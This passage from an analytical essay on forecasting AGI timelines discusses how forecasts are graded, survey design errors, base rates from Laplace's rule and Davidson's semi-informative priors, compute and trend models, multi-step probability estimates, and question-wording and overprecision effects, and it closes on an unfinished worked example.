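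A judge can rule on events that no instrument measures, but can also grade generously. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the annual State of AI Report, which includes forecasts for the coming year and grades for the previous year's. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the verdicts since 2018. One 2021 forecast was that a smaller type of model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. The best accuracy was then 90.88%. The model cited in the verdict scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, but the forecast was still graded as correct.

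The 2026 grading was stricter. One forecast would come true only if a major retailer made more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and spending on advertising by AI agents reached $5 billion. The graders could not confirm either figure, so they recorded a miss. They gave only a "partial" to a forecast that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery, because people did not broadly agree on how much the reported discoveries mattered.

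The last of the nine new forecasts reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't define AGI, and its deadline is unclear. The review comes out in autumn, so a system released in December 2027 would arrive in the right year but after the forecast was graded. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), argues that in a year one person will say AGI is here and another that it is far off, and nobody will be able to prove either wrong. Readers at least learned from the failed shopping forecast that agents were making purchases, but not yet many.

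Lee also presents a defence, which is that the line may be more of a tenth-anniversary declaration than a measurement, and that the choice of definition partly determines the date, since AGI is decades away under a strict definition and already here under a loose one. That is true, but it is a better reason to publish several definitions, each with its own date, than to publish none.

LEAP settles its AGI question by a majority vote of its panel, which gives a clear result even though performance in every non-physical occupation is hard to observe. But the vote may lag the event, because panellists will want to see studies from many kinds of work, and those take time. If they need three years on average to be convinced, a median of 2050 for the vote means about 2047 for AGI itself. Hype could also produce a majority too early. LEAP's organisers plan to run it only through 2028, so there may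 be no panel to vote on most of the dates that panellists consider likely.

### A forecast of the panel mistaken for a forecast of the world

In its first survey, in summer 2025, LEAP described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario was the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as the chance of each scenario.

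Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal then distinguished three quantities that the report had conflated: the chance that progress is rapid, the chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that chooses it.

The share of the panel that chooses an option can differ widely from the chance that the option comes top. A forecaster who is certain that 40% of the panel will choose "rapid", 35% "moderate" and 25% "slow" should answer 40% for the share choosing "rapid" and 100% for the chance that "rapid" comes top.

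The chance of rapid progress differs from both, because panels make mistakes. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it, and a 20% chance of wrongly declaring it if progress is not rapid. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%.

The extra 13 points come entirely from her doubts about the panel. The best answer for the share also depends on how the organisers score it. By titotal's calculation, a forecaster with similar beliefs should say 35% if the penalty is the squared error, as it was in LEAP, and 20% if it is the absolute error. This is because squared error rewards forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, while absolute error rewards forecasting the median.

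Few respondents can have worked this out. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it. We therefore can't infer the experts' probability of rapid progress from the 23%. Bouchard also pointed out, in the comments on titotal's post, that even the "slow" scenario has household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, so panellists who expected less progress had no option that fitted.

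The institute corrected all three passages. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the design on the grounds that they can score a forecast of the panel's vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, and that they trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. They added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, which titotal accepted as a fair point. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding a question about the panel that can be scored. This seems right, since readers cannot tell from a single number whether a respondent doubts that progress will be rapid or doubts that the panel will judge it correctly.

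The later AGI question has a similar structure, but this time the institute reported it correctly. A panellist might give AGI an 85% chance of arriving before 2100, and give the panel a 90% chance of recognising it if it does and a 20% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The panellist would then answer 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20, or about 80%, which was the median expert's answer.

### What the forecast assumes

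Respondents answered the HLMI question on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the 2047 date excludes scenarios in which a world war or pandemic stops research. It is less clear whether the date also excludes regulation. A treaty that halts the training of large AI systems would disrupt AI research, but a respondent might not consider the disruption negative, or major for science as a whole. The AI Futures Project's August assumption that progress is as fast as technically feasible is more definite.

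Such a condition helps isolate the technical question, but most plans have to allow for disruption. To remove the condition, a forecaster needs the probability of a disruption and the probability that the milestone arrives despite one. Suppose HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 without a disruption and a 15% chance with one, and the chance of a disruption before then is 20%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 15%, or 43%.

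The adjustment grows with the horizon, so a clause that hardly matters for 2031 could dominate the forecast for 2126. If a major disruption has a 1% chance of starting in any given year, the chance of at least one is about 5% over 5 years, 18% over 20, 39% over 50 and 63% over 100.

### A specification to copy

The version below adapts LEAP's definition, the most exact in the table. It replaces the vote on whether AGI exists with a ruling on when it arrived, so that slow agreement does not make the recorded date later. Forecasters interested in physical work or economic effects can change the event and keep the rest.

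- Event: a commercially available AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it costs at most five times as much as the human labour.
- Evidence: published tests on a random sample of at least 50 such occupations, in which assessors compare AI and human work without knowing which is which. The system has to meet the standard in all of them.
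- Judges: three named people who currently disagree about timelines. They rule by majority every January and appoint their own successors.
- Date: the day the successful system went on sale, even if the evidence came later.
- Deadlines: 31 October 2031, 2046, 2076 and 2126. For each one the judges answer yes or no, with no partial credit.
- Conditions: none. The probabilities allow for war, regulation and pauses. A forecast that assumes these away goes on a separate line with the assumption written beside it.
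- Doubts about the judges: the forecaster gives the probability of the event itself, and separately the probability that the judges will rule that it has happened.

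## Turning evidence into probabilities for 5, 20, 50 and 100 years

Measured trends in AI are the best evidence for the first few years, but nobody can extrapolate them to 2076. Probabilities for the later deadlines depend more on how long difficult research usually takes. It helps to start with that base rate and then decide how far recent news about AI should move it.

### The base rate

In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for something that has failed to happen every year so far. Suppose each year of AI research has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and that the forecaster initially considers every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those values, which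 is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of *n* + *m* failures in a row is likewise 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Given *n* failures so far, the chance that the next *m* years also fail is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), and the chance of success within those *m* years is

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

For a single year this is 1/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. People usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so *n* is 70 in 2026. The rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of AGI in the next year, and about 7%, 22%, 41% and 58% within 5, 20, 50 and 100 years.

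The trouble is the starting assumption. Someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first decade. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, 1/*k*. The chance of success within *m* more years becomes

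*m*/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case *k* = 2. A larger *k* has the same effect as adding *k* − 2 imaginary failures to the record. A forecaster who chooses *k* gives AGI an even chance of arriving within the first *k* − 1 years of research. The table applies the formula from October 2026.

| First-year chance | By 2031 | By 2046 | By 2076 | By 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 7% | 22% | 41% | 58% |
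| 1/100 | 3% | 11% | 23% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 1% | 5% | 12% | 21% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

To choose *k*, Davidson looked for projects that resemble AGI. He listed 11 major advances that scientific fields had pursued and achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the fields that failed, he conservatively estimated a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of work, which corresponds to *k* = 300. Well-known mathematical conjectures suggest a higher rate, since an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggested to him that *k* should be above 130. He settled on a range of 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

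Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the results depend very heavily on this choice. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the method useless because AGI has no clear first attempt whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. That objection is fair for the first year taken alone, but a forecaster can set *k* by looking at how often ambitious fields succeed within 50 or 100 years, though the historical evidence is thin.

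Seventy years without AGI is only weak evidence against it for anyone who expected a long wait. With *k* = 300, those years lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson also tried counting each year without AGI twice, which suits a forecaster who is less sure how hard the problem is. With *k* = 100, that lowered the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's alternative counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years to date as one attempt. He assumed growth of 4.3% a year for a typical research field and about 11% for AI, which makes one year of AI research worth about two and a half ordinary years. With *k* = 300, this raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. The same adjustment from 2026 gives roughly 3% for 5 years, 9% for 20, 21% for 50 and 34%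 for 100. The 100-year figure is hard to take literally, because a century of 11% growth would multiply the number of researchers by about 34,000.

When he instead counted increases in the computing power used in the largest training run, his central figure for 2036 was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to a start date of 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. His overall forecast, a weighted mix of all three units, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

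The base rate ignores everything about AI's results except that AGI has not arrived. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the AI systems of the time were so far from AGI. Given the progress since then, it probably now makes them too low. A forecaster can correct for this by multiplying odds. Suppose the progress of the past few years is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2046 as if it doesn't. The 5% in the table is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by ten gives 10 to 19, or about 34%.

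### Compute and trend models

Forecasters use models of AI progress to estimate how strong that evidence is. The older models are based on how much computing power AGI would need and when developers will have it. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, then in 1999 revised the date to 2040. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a system comparable to the human brain. She counted better algorithms as extra computing power and arrived at a median of 2050. The combined quantity is known as effective compute.

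Anchors of this kind leave the compute requirement very uncertain. Davidson's report uses an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years of learning. Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems performed the equivalent of 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers need 17 years to get from the lower figure to the higher. If it grows threefold a year, they need 36.

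The AI Futures Project's model relies on measurements of AI systems instead of the brain. It first estimates when an automated coder will arrive, then simulates how AI improves its own research until it reaches TED-AI. Until this August, the model based the first estimate on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The August revision added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, and the model extrapolates the amount above 1. For revenue, the group fits a curve relating AI capability to the leading company's annual revenue and guesses what revenue an automated coder would bring.

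Simple versions of these extrapolations show where the uncertainty comes from. In each, the time remaining is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time per doubling. The task-length row uses a 2,000-hour working year and METR's result of about 3.1 hours at 80% success. The revenue row uses the group's older calculation of when AI revenue would reach roughly the size of the world economy. All results except that row's 72 months are calculated here from the stated assumptions.

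| Input | Main assumptions | Time needed | With one assumption changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, from May 2026 | One year of work needed, doubling every 4 months | 37 months | Three years of work needed: 44 months. Doubling every 5.5 months: 51 months |
| Coding uplift, from August 2026 | 2× now, 20× needed, excess doubling every 5 months | 21 months | 32× needed: 25 months. 4× now: 13 months. 1.04× now: 44 months |
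| Revenue, from December 2025 | $20 billion now, $100 trillion needed, growing 4.1-fold a year | 72 months | $10 trillion needed: 53 months. Doubling each year: 147 months |

For task length, the doubling time matters more than the target in this table. In April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, according to the AI Futures Project. If the doubling time stays constant, that cut shortens the time to the target by 14 months, to 37. The shape of the trend can matter even more. The 37 months fall to 25 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and rise to 57 if each takes 10% more.

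Coding uplift is hard to forecast mainly because its current size is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI sped up programmers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey of Anthropic's own staff, the average answer was a factor of 4. Revenue is hard to forecast mainly because it's unclear how long the growth can last, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

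Kokotajlo found that his guesses for all three inputs led to nearly the same date for the automated coder, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weak support for a narrower range of dates, because he chose all the inputs himself, the calculations share assumptions about computing power, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, is a partial check on the AI Futures model. That model had 33 parameters, and Kwa objected that changing just one of them could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether successive doublings of task length get easier. Kwa's own model has eight parameters and does not use task length. It tracks *f*, the fraction of AI research tasks that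 AI can do. People do the rest, so their work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is twice as fast when *f* is 50% and 100 times as fast when it is 99%. The model's median date for *f* reaching 99% is in 2032.

Much of the spread in Kwa's model comes from how quickly better AI leads to more automation. In his range, raising the share of automated tasks from 50% to 73% takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute. He puts growth at 2.6-fold a year for computing power and 5-fold for software, or 13-fold combined. At that pace, without acceleration, going from 40% to 99% would take about three years at the low end of the range and eight at the high end. His other influential parameter is how fast further software improvements get harder to find.

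Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But forecasts for 2046 and later depend largely on the probability of a stall or slowdown, which his model does not estimate. He also drew the model's inputs from distributions with fixed limits, so the simulations never include a value much worse than he expected.

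Forecasters therefore have to widen their ranges somewhat by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland's model run gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90% chance by 2062. He moved these dates to mid-2032 and 2085, and his main reasons for the later median were possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. In August his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered his model's probabilities from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, because the output felt too confident. Both the adjustments and the models are hard to check, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* criticises the models for lacking independent validation.

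### Multiplying the steps

Another method is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applied it to AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
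| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Delays prompted by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% |
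| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The list is useful because it includes obstacles that a trend line leaves out. The probabilities of the last five steps multiply to 38%, so on these numbers transformative AGI by 2043 would be unlikely even if the technology were certain to work.

The product is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%. If it were 79%, the product would be 10%, and if it were 93%, the product would be 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. They say this could mislead if the probabilities didn't fully assume success at the earlier steps, or if the estimate left out other routes to the same result, but they believe they avoided both errors.

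The first error is easy to make because the steps are correlated. Suppose each of ten steps has a 60% chance on its own. If they are independent, all ten succeed 0.6% of the time. If success at the first raises the chance of each later step to 90%, the figure is 23%. A world that has invented AGI algorithms by 2035 probably has rapid progress, heavy investment and years left to cut costs, so its chances at the later steps should be much better than they look today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted for this, for example by assuming that such a world would build chip factories far faster than today. Readers have to judge whether the adjusted figures of 16% and 46% are high enough.

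Splitting a forecast into separate steps also makes it easy to forget that good results in one area can make up for poor results in another. Very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for new chip factories, and AI that can do research might design the robots. If a forecast leaves out an independent route with a 10% chance, the true total is just over 10%, however carefully the forecaster worked out the 0.4%. The 0.4% is therefore better read as a warning about a demanding definition and a short deadline than as a reliable probability. It is an even bigger underestimate for a milestone that doesn't require robots, such as the one in the specification above.

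### Why the tail is long

None of these methods gives much guidance beyond 2050, so the later probabilities depend largely on how the hazard rate changes over time. The simplest assumption is that AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving in every year, which makes the chance that it arrives within *m* years 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵐ. For a median of 12 years, the same as Ord's, *h* must be 5.6%, which leaves almost no chance that AGI takes more than a century.

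But nobody knows the hazard rate, and uncertainty about it changes the curve. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of AGI is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. The average for the first year is 11%. The chance of going ten years without AGI is 11% if the yearly rate is 20%, and 82% if it is 2%. So if ten years pass without AGI, the probability of the 20% rate falls from 50% to about 12%, and the average hazard falls to about 4%. The average falls, even though each possible rate is constant, because the forecaster has learned that the lower rate is more likely.

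The base-rate formula has the same property. Setting *k* + *n* − 1 to 12 gives a chance of *m*/(12 + *m*) within *m* years, which again has a 12-year median. This fits a forecaster whose 80% range for the yearly chance runs from roughly 0.9% to 17%.

| Belief about the hazard rate | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 5.6% | 25.1% | 68.5% | 94.4% | 99.7% |
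| Unsure, with the same median | 29.4% | 62.5% | 80.6% | 89.3% |

The two forecasts differ little in 2031 and 2046, but the uncertain forecaster gives more than three times as much probability to AGI not arriving within 50 years, and over 30 times as much to it not arriving within 100. The uncertain forecaster's last three figures are close to Ord's, although Ord did not use this formula. A forecast can therefore have a long tail without any particular theory of why AGI might be difficult.

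If AGI still needs several steps in sequence, the hazard starts low, rises as the steps are completed, and falls only later. Davidson tried such models and found that after a few decades their hazards were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. The difference matters mainly for the five-year forecast, which should be lower if the forecaster can name a step that will take most of those five years.

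### A mixture worked through

A forecaster who takes both the trend models and the base rate seriously can assign a probability to each of three possible worlds. In the fast world, current methods and AI's own help with research are enough to produce AGI, which has a 15% chance of arriving each year, about the peak rate on Kokotajlo's March curve. In the slow world, AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet, and the yearly chance is 2%. That is somewhat above the 1 in 72 from Laplace's rule, because the field now has far more people and money than it had for most of its history. In the third world, AGI never arrives, because it is impossible, governments ban it permanently or civilisation collapses first.

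The weights here are 35%, 50% and 15%. They are only an example, though Davidson's own starting weight for AGI being impossible was 10% in his central case and 20% in his most sceptical one. The probability for 2031 is

0.35 × 55.6% + 0.50 × 9.6% + 0.15 × 0% = 24%.

| | Weight | By 2031 | By 2046 | By 2076 | By 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast world | 35% | 56% | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
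| Slow world | 50% | 10% | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| Never | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Whole forecast** | **100%** | **24%** | **50%** | **67%** | **78%** |
| Effect of moving 10 points from slow to fast | | +5 | +6 | +4 | +1 |
| Effect of moving 10 points from slow to never | | −1 | −3 | −6 | −9 |

The last two rows show which judgements deserve the most work. The 2031 and 2046 forecasts depend most on the choice between fast and slow, so evidence about current methods is worth studying closely. That choice hardly affects the 2126 forecast, so the forecaster's time is better spent on whether AGI might never arrive.

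The median is 2046. Without the "never" world, the conditional median is late 2039, almost seven years earlier. The 80% band starts in mid-2028 and has no upper limit, because the cumulative probability can never exceed 85%. A forecaster in this position should report that the band is open-ended rather than invent an end date.

### Checking the curve

Breaking the cumulative probabilities into periods reveals some mistakes. The example gives 24% to the first five years, 26% to the next 15, 17% to the next 30 and 11% to the last 50, leaving 22% for later or never. These five figures must add up to 100%, and none can be negative. The average hazard rate, meaning the yearly chance of AGI if it has not yet arrived, is about 5.4%, 2.8%, 1.3% and 0.9% in the four periods. The rate could rise again after 2076, but a forecaster who predicts this should be able to say what would cause it.

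Forecasters can also check their probabilities by imagining that a deadline has passed. If AGI has not arrived by October 2031, the example implies a 34% chance that it arrives in the following 15 years. A forecaster who would say 50% on that day needs to revise the forecast now. If the 24% for 2031 stays the same, the probability for 2046 becomes 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.50, or 62%.

A second curve, for the same specification with physical work added, should never be higher than the first. If the two curves are identical, the forecaster is either certain that robots will be ready in time or has not accounted for the extra condition.

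Finally, the forecast can be compared with the base rate. Going from a base rate of 5% to a forecast of 50% for AGI by 2046 multiplies the odds by 19, which implies that the evidence about AI is 19 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Starting from Laplace's 22%, the factor is about 3.5. A forecaster who can't explain why the evidence is that strong has reason to either move the forecast towards the base rate or argue for a different base rate.

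## Asking for probabilities: question wording and bands that are too narrow

Even after weighing the evidence, a forecaster can give quite different numbers depending on how the question is asked. People tend to forecast later arrival when asked "How likely is AGI by 2046?" than when asked "By what year is AGI 50% likely?". They also tend to state ranges that are too narrow for what they know.

### One belief, two questions

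ESPAI tested the effect of wording by splitting its respondents at random. Half gave a probability for a stated year (fixed-year questions), and the other half gave a year for a stated probability (fixed-probability questions). Each person answered the same type throughout, so any large difference between the groups should come from the wording.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, respondents gave systematically later forecasts when asked how likely a milestone was by a fixed year than when asked in which year it would reach a fixed probability. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023, Grace and colleagues found a 50% date of 2057 in the fixed-year group and 2040 in the fixed-probability group. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers before any curve-fitting, and they show a similar gap.

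| Years from 2023 | Probability of HLMI, fixed-probability group | Probability of HLMI, fixed-year group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | |
| 10 | | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | |

The fixed-year group's forecasts reached 10% and 50% probability twice as many years out as the fixed-probability group's. The wording may affect the width of the band even more. The fixed-probability answers give an 80% band of 45 years, from 5 to 50 years out. The fixed-year band starts at 10 years and ends beyond the last year in the question. If the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% point would be four times the 40-year median, just as the median is four times the 10% point. The band would then end at 160 years and be 150 years wide. This extrapolation is rough, but the fixed-year group clearly gave much more probability to a late arrival.

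The effect also appears for narrower milestones. Respondents asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. In the group asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. For FAOL, the gap was smaller at the one point where the medians are easy to compare. The median for a 10% chance was 40 years in one group and 50 years in the other. The fixed-year questions stopped at 50 years, so they show little about when those respondents thought FAOL would become likely, and finding out would require asking about later years.

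Grace and colleagues say they do not know which wording is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. The survey's 2047 date for HLMI therefore combines quite different answers from two groups. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided, because part of the spread comes from the questions.

One possible reason for the gap is that "By what year is it 90% likely?" implies that the probability will reach 90% at some point. Respondents who accept this have to make their probabilities climb to 90% by a date that feels reasonable. With a fixed-year question, they can give low probabilities at every horizon. But that wording may have its own bias, since people with no firm view can fall back on a cautious-sounding 10% or 30%. We can't tell from the survey which effect is larger.

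In 2023 the organisers discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 respondents because their probabilities fell as the deadline moved later. Anyone collecting forecasts can catch this error immediately and ask the person to try again.

### The same forecasters, a few months apart

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by certain dates. After the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI more directly in a survey. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the two sets of answers. The tournament rows below include only people who also took the survey.

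| Event | Asked in | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | Tournament | 21% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2100 | Tournament | 75% | 86% |
| AGI by 2070 | Survey | 13% | 25% |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world GDP growth above 15% in a year | Survey | 3.8% | 16% |
| World GDP growth above 15% in a year by 2100 | Survey | 3% | 10% |

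A straight line between the superforecasters' two tournament answers gives about 43% for 2070, but their survey answer for that year was 13%, lower than even their tournament answer for 2050.

The survey differed from the tournament in much more than wording, though. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally large transformation, and Bostrom might well declare that AGI exists before AI meets that definition. Only about 30 superforecasters had answered the Bostrom question, against 78 for the survey. The tournament rewarded accuracy and had people work in teams, while the survey did neither. OpenAI also released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the tournament closed and while the survey was open. That probably didn't cause the drop, since an impressive new AI system should have made people expect AGI sooner. The stricter definition and the different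 set of respondents are more likely causes, so the 30-point gap can't be attributed to wording alone.

The last two rows are a better test, because they describe the same event and come from the same survey. Growth above 15% by 2070 is also growth above 15% by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. Yet the experts gave 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. If the same 58 experts answered both questions, as the matching totals suggest, at least some of them contradicted themselves. The 2070 question used the term "transformative AI" for the event, while the 2100 question mentioned only GDP. The experts may have thought about what AI could do when answering the first, and about how rarely economies grow that fast when answering the second.

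People answer differently when asked whether they agree with a statement than when asked for a probability. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts the figures were about 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain much of the gap. Some people evidently agree with a prediction they consider less likely than not, so agreement is a poor substitute for a probability.

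Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were far lower when the question included example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but the result is a reason for caution about the ends of a timeline distribution, where the probabilities are small and most people have nothing familiar to compare them with.

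### Why people's bands are too narrow

Psychologists usually measure overprecision with questions that have known numerical answers, such as the length of a river. They ask for a range that should contain the answer with, say, 80% probability, then count how often it does. In a classic experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa found that the true values fell outside people's widest ranges far more often than the stated probabilities implied. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that ranges were less overprecise when people gave the low and high ends as answers to separate questions, perhaps because each question made them look for reasons the true value might lie toward that end.

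Peter Juslin and colleagues have an explanation for why people are better at judging a range than at producing one. It rests on the fact that people can recall only a few relevant cases. Suppose a forecaster remembers how long four comparable technologies took to develop and uses the shortest and longest times as the ends of a range. If AGI is a fifth case of the same kind, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third, fourth or fifth among the five. It falls outside the range if it ranks first or last, so the range contains it only three times in five. With *n* remembered cases, the chance is

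(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

A forecaster would need nine comparable cases for the range from lowest to highest to count as an 80% band. Few people can name nine technologies that resemble AGI, and many would drop the most extreme cases as flukes, narrowing the range further.

If someone else proposes a range and asks how likely it is to contain the answer, the forecaster can count how many of the four remembered cases fall inside. If the range covers 80% of such cases, each remembered case has an 80% chance of being inside, so the counted share is also 80% on average. An estimate from four cases is crude, but it isn't biased towards overconfidence. This simple model leaves out a lot about how people think, but it suggests that it is useful to write down a band, put it away, and later estimate the chance that it contains the answer as if someone else had proposed it.

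We can't yet check AGI forecasts against outcomes, but one XPT range already looks too narrow at the early end. The tournament asked when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and a set of coding problems. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, which leaves 5% for dates before 2035. Hadshar describes the criteria as weaker than those for Metaculus's "first general AI system", which the Metaculus community in July 2026 expected by October 2032. If that community is right, an event to which the superforecasters gave about a 5% chance is more likely than not. This only compares one forecast with another, and the superforecasters' range may have been centred too late as well as being too narrow. The experts' range began in 2029, so it includes the Metaculus date.

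### Filling every bin

Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge (2010) developed a method called SPIES (subjective probability interval estimates), which asks people for probabilities instead of a range. The researcher divides all the possible answers into bins, the person gives each bin a probability, totalling 100%, and the researcher calculates a range from those probabilities. In their experiments, these ranges contained the true answer more often than ranges that people stated directly. The method makes people consider outcomes they might otherwise have ignored. It also asks them to judge given intervals, which is the easier task according to Juslin.

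A timeline forecast needs a bin for "never". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. It asked respondents for the years by which machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and let them tick "never" instead of naming a year. This is better than forcing them to name one, but it records little about how much probability they put on "never". Someone who puts 15% on "never" and someone who puts 45% on it would both name a year for 50% and tick "never" for 90%.

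ESPAI respondents typed their answers into a text field, and the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years. A few such answers raised the mean for the 90% date of HLMI to 457,000 years, while the median was 50. That mean implies that only about four of the roughly 875 people in the fixed-probability group volunteered "never". The question's no-disruption assumption rules out some of the ways HLMI might never arrive, but four is still very few when LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance of no agreed AGI before 2100. Including a bin labelled "never" makes forecasters at least consider that outcome, because they have to assign it a probability.

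Bins can distort answers too. Someone with no idea where to start may spread the probability evenly and adjust from there. With four bins ending in 2031, 2046, 2076 and 2126, plus "later" and "never", an even spread gives 33% by 2046. Splitting the first 20 years into four five-year bins makes eight bins in total and raises that figure to 50%. Forecasters can check for this by answering again a few days later with different bin boundaries.

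Most of the laboratory studies used quantities that were already known, such as the length of a river. AGI timelines can depend on wars, regulation and ideas that nobody has had yet. People forecasting AGI therefore have less to go on, so their bands are probably too narrow as well, but these studies can't show by how much. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Someone who has read about overprecision may stretch a band by a century without any reason to think the milestone could take that long, which makes the forecast less sharp with no benefit.

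### The procedure on one forecaster

The following procedure combines these ideas. Suppose a forecaster called Maria applies it to the AGI specification above in October 2026. Her first answers are the median ESPAI answers for HLMI, counted from 2026. Maria is only an illustration, because the two sets of answers came from different people in the survey, but one person can easily hold both.

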